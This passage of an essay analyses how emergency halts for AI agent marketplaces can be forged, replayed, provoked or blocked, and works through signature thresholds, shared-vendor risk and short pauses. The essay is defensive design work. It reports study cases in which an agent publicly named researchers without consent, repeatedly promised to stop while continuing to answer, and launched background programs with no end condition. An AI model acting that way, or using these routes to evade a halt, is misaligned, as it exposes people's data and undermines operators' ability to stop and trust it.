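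Another agent in the study withstood more than 14 attempts to claim authority with fake administrator tags and similar text. This resistance helps against forged orders, but it might also lead an agent to dismiss a genuine halt message typed into a chat. Software that the conversation cannot influence should therefore determine whether the agent obeys.

### Forged and replayed halts

The usual defense against a forged halt is a digital signature, which would have defeated the false name in Ash's private channel. But operators have to guard their signing keys and replace stolen ones quickly, and anyone without a key can't stop anything. In July 2026, Hugging Face saw the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, but if halts had required signatures, it would have had to convince a keyholder. A channel for unsigned warnings could get such evidence to a keyholder without letting strangers order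 a halt.

A signature does not prevent replay, in which an attacker copies a genuine halt message and sends it again later. Suppose the grocery chain, A, signs a halt message on Monday. A competitor could resend the message on Friday and stop everyone's agents without any key, because A's signature would still be valid.

Expiry times and serial numbers prevent this. Monday's message might carry the number 41 and be valid only until 10:05. An operator's software would reject the message after that time, and would also reject a second copy of number 41 that arrived sooner. The expiry time limits when the message can take effect, not how long the halt lasts, so a message that expires at 10:05 can order a halt until noon.

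These checks can also cause a genuine halt to fail. If a message takes six minutes to pass through several companies and expires after five, the last company will ignore it. A wrong clock can have the same effect. Serial numbers also depend on reliable records. An operator that restores its halt software from an earlier copy may lose the record that it has already obeyed number 41, and could obey it again if the message is resent before it expires.

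Restart messages need the same protection, or an attacker could reuse last week's restart message to lift today's halt. Each restart message should identify the halt it ends.

### Provoked halts

An attacker does not need to forge a stop signal if they can create the conditions for a genuine one, for example by flooding a bank with requests until its waiting time passes the threshold that triggers a halt. They can also provoke a person into stopping an agent. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, the owner of two agents saw them answering each other, feared an endless loop and took one of them down, although a user had been prompting them every few messages. That misunderstanding was accidental, but a competitor could cause the same one deliberately.

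Agents can also be talked into stopping. An agent called Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained. The researcher rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded a bigger one, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash's owner then told it to stay, and it did. In the meantime, Ash had announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it answered whenever someone new addressed it. Pressure can therefore make an agent promise to stop when it has no means of doing so.

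Signatures don't help here, because the operator who signs the halt believes it is needed. Limiting a halt's scope reduces what the attacker gains. If a flood of orders from one account can stop only that account's agents, an attacker who wants to shut down a dairy has to take over the dairy's account first. The scope should be set by where the danger is, not by how the network is laid out. Pawlik warned that an emergency call on digital railway radio could spread across 40 to 50 km, well beyond the area at risk.

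A narrow halt can miss part of a real fault. If the duplicate orders have already spread from the dairy's agent to the freight broker's, stopping only the dairy's agent leaves trucks on the way to collect them. Operators could allow a narrow halt on weak evidence and require stronger evidence to widen it, but the fault would keep spreading while they gathered that evidence.

### Blocked halts

An attacker who benefits from a fault may want to block a real halt message. Shapira and colleagues made an agent's mail server unusable with about ten emails, each with an attachment of roughly 10 MB. An operator that received halt messages only at that address would have missed them.

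Keeping an agent busy could also prevent a halt if the agent has to read the halt message itself. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, two agents kept talking for at least nine days after a researcher told them to respond to each other. They also cite a 2025 study in which malicious text trapped agents in endless loops more than 80 percent of the time. In another of their tests, a request to monitor a file led Ash to start two background programs with no end condition. A halt that stopped only the conversation would have left both programs running.

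Sending the same signed message over several channels makes it harder to block. If each of three independent channels fails 5 percent of the time, all three fail together about once in 8,000 attempts. But every channel needs maintenance and testing, and three channels that run through the same cloud company may all fail at once.

Operators can also set their agents to stop when they lose contact with the halt system. The system would regularly send agents a signed, dated message giving the number of the latest halt. An agent's software would stop it if no such message arrived on any channel for five minutes, or if the number showed that the agent had missed a halt. An attacker could then no longer keep a faulty agent running by blocking every channel.

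However, the same attacker, or an outage like those at credential issuers, could stop healthy agents by cutting them off. Stopping by default therefore suits agents whose work can wait, but not one that keeps medicines cold, unless a person or simpler equipment can take over.

### How many signatures seven operators should require

The best threshold for the marketplace's seven operators depends on the odds of stolen keys and silent operators. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance of obtaining each operator's key, independently of the others. The probability that the thief obtains at least *k* of the seven keys is

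*P*(false halt) = Σ C(7, *i*) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99⁷⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to 7

where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* operators out of seven. If one signature is enough, the thief can order a false halt with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8 percent. If the halt needs three, the probability falls to about 0.0034 percent.

Now suppose the danger is real, and each operator has a 10 percent chance of not responding in time. With a threshold of three, the halt fails only if at least five operators don't respond, which happens about 0.018 percent of the time. With a threshold of five, it fails if at least three don't respond, which happens 2.6 percent of the time.

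On these figures, requiring three signatures is better than requiring five for most marketplaces. Even a fourth is hard to justify, because it removes nearly all of the remaining 0.0034 percent risk of a false halt but raises the risk of missing a real emergency from 0.018 to 0.27 percent. If attempted thefts and real emergencies are equally common, the fourth signature is worthwhile only if a false halt does at least about 76 times as much damage as a missed emergency.

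### When operators share a vendor

This calculation assumes that each key's theft is independent of the others. But suppose three of the seven operators store their keys with the same security company. Each key still has a 1 percent chance of theft, but a thief who breaks into that company gets all three. The company also alerts the three operators' staff, so an outage there, which has a 10 percent probability, stops alerts to all three at once.

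| Signatures required | False halt, independent operators | False halt, three share a vendor | Real halt fails, independent operators | Real halt fails, three share a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 4.9% | 0.00001% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 1.1% | 0.0006% | 0.037% |
| 3 | 0.0034% | 1.0% | 0.018% | 0.52% |
| 4 | 0.00003% | 0.039% | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.0000002% | 0.0006% | 2.6% | 10% |

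With a threshold of three, a false halt is now about 300 times as likely, because one break-in yields enough keys. A real halt is also about 30 times as likely to fail. Requiring a fourth signature makes more sense here, since it would be justified if a false halt were at least about three times as damaging as a missed one.

A better remedy is to count the vendor's three customers as one signer. The marketplace would then have five independent signers and still require three signatures. The risk of a false halt would fall from 1.0 percent to about 0.001 percent, while the risk of failing to halt when necessary would rise only from 0.52 percent to 0.86 percent. But the three companies would lose influence, and every operator would have to disclose its vendors, including those its vendors rely on.

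Many railway sites can fail together without an attack. In March 2022, a failure of electronic traffic control systems disabled 19 Polish control centers and led to the cancellation of 457 trains, according to Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. Independent failures would almost never disable so many centers at once.

A vendor may also have its own reasons to stop its customers' systems. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes a Polish case in which trains would not run after a rival of their manufacturer serviced them. Hackers hired by the rival found code that immobilized trains under certain conditions, such as spending more than ten days at a competitor's workshop. They suspected that the manufacturer had put it there to win back repair work. A company that writes the halt software for several agent operators could likewise stop their agents without stealing any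 keys. To guard against this, operators would need to inspect the software or use different suppliers, and both are expensive.

### A short pause that one operator can order

A marketplace can avoid some of this tradeoff by letting any one operator order a short pause and requiring several to extend it. Polish railways have long had something similar. Anyone can stop the trains, but the dispatcher and driver then check whether the alarm is genuine. If it isn't, the trains start moving again within minutes, Merchel said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*.

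Suppose one signature pauses the seven operators' agents for ten minutes, and two more signatures extend the pause. An operator that notices duplicate orders can then stop them at once, without waking anyone else. A thief with one stolen key can also trigger the pause, so the 6.8 percent risk remains, but the loss is now ten minutes, and stopping the marketplace for a day still takes three keys.

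Without a further limit, the thief could order a new pause as soon as the last one ended. The marketplace could therefore allow each operator one pause a day and suspend that right if nobody else supports the pause. Two faulty operators could then cause at most 20 minutes of disruption a day. The limit would also apply to an honest operator that noticed a real alarm the others had missed, and that operator would have to persuade another to order the next pause.

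The agents restart when the pause ends unless two of the other six operators have signed an extension, so the length of the pause matters. If each operator has a 90 percent chance of responding within ten minutes, a ten-minute pause fails to be extended about 0.006 percent of the time. With a two-minute pause, perhaps only half would respond in time, and the extension would fail 11 percent of the time. An attacker who wanted the duplicate orders to continue would only need to delay the other operators' staff until the pause ran out. Keeping the agents stopped until several operators agreed to restart them would prevent that, but one stolen key could then close the marketplace indefinitely.

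Even a ten-minute pause can be valuable to an attacker. A competitor could pause the marketplace just before the dairy's offer to a large customer expired, and the dairy would have little chance of compensation for a wrongful halt. Extending every deadline by the length of the pause would remove that incentive. A pause can also cause physical harm as soon as it starts, as the stops on Wrocław's bridges might have done. A single signature should therefore block only new orders and payments, and let agents finish steps such as directing a loaded truck to a cold store.
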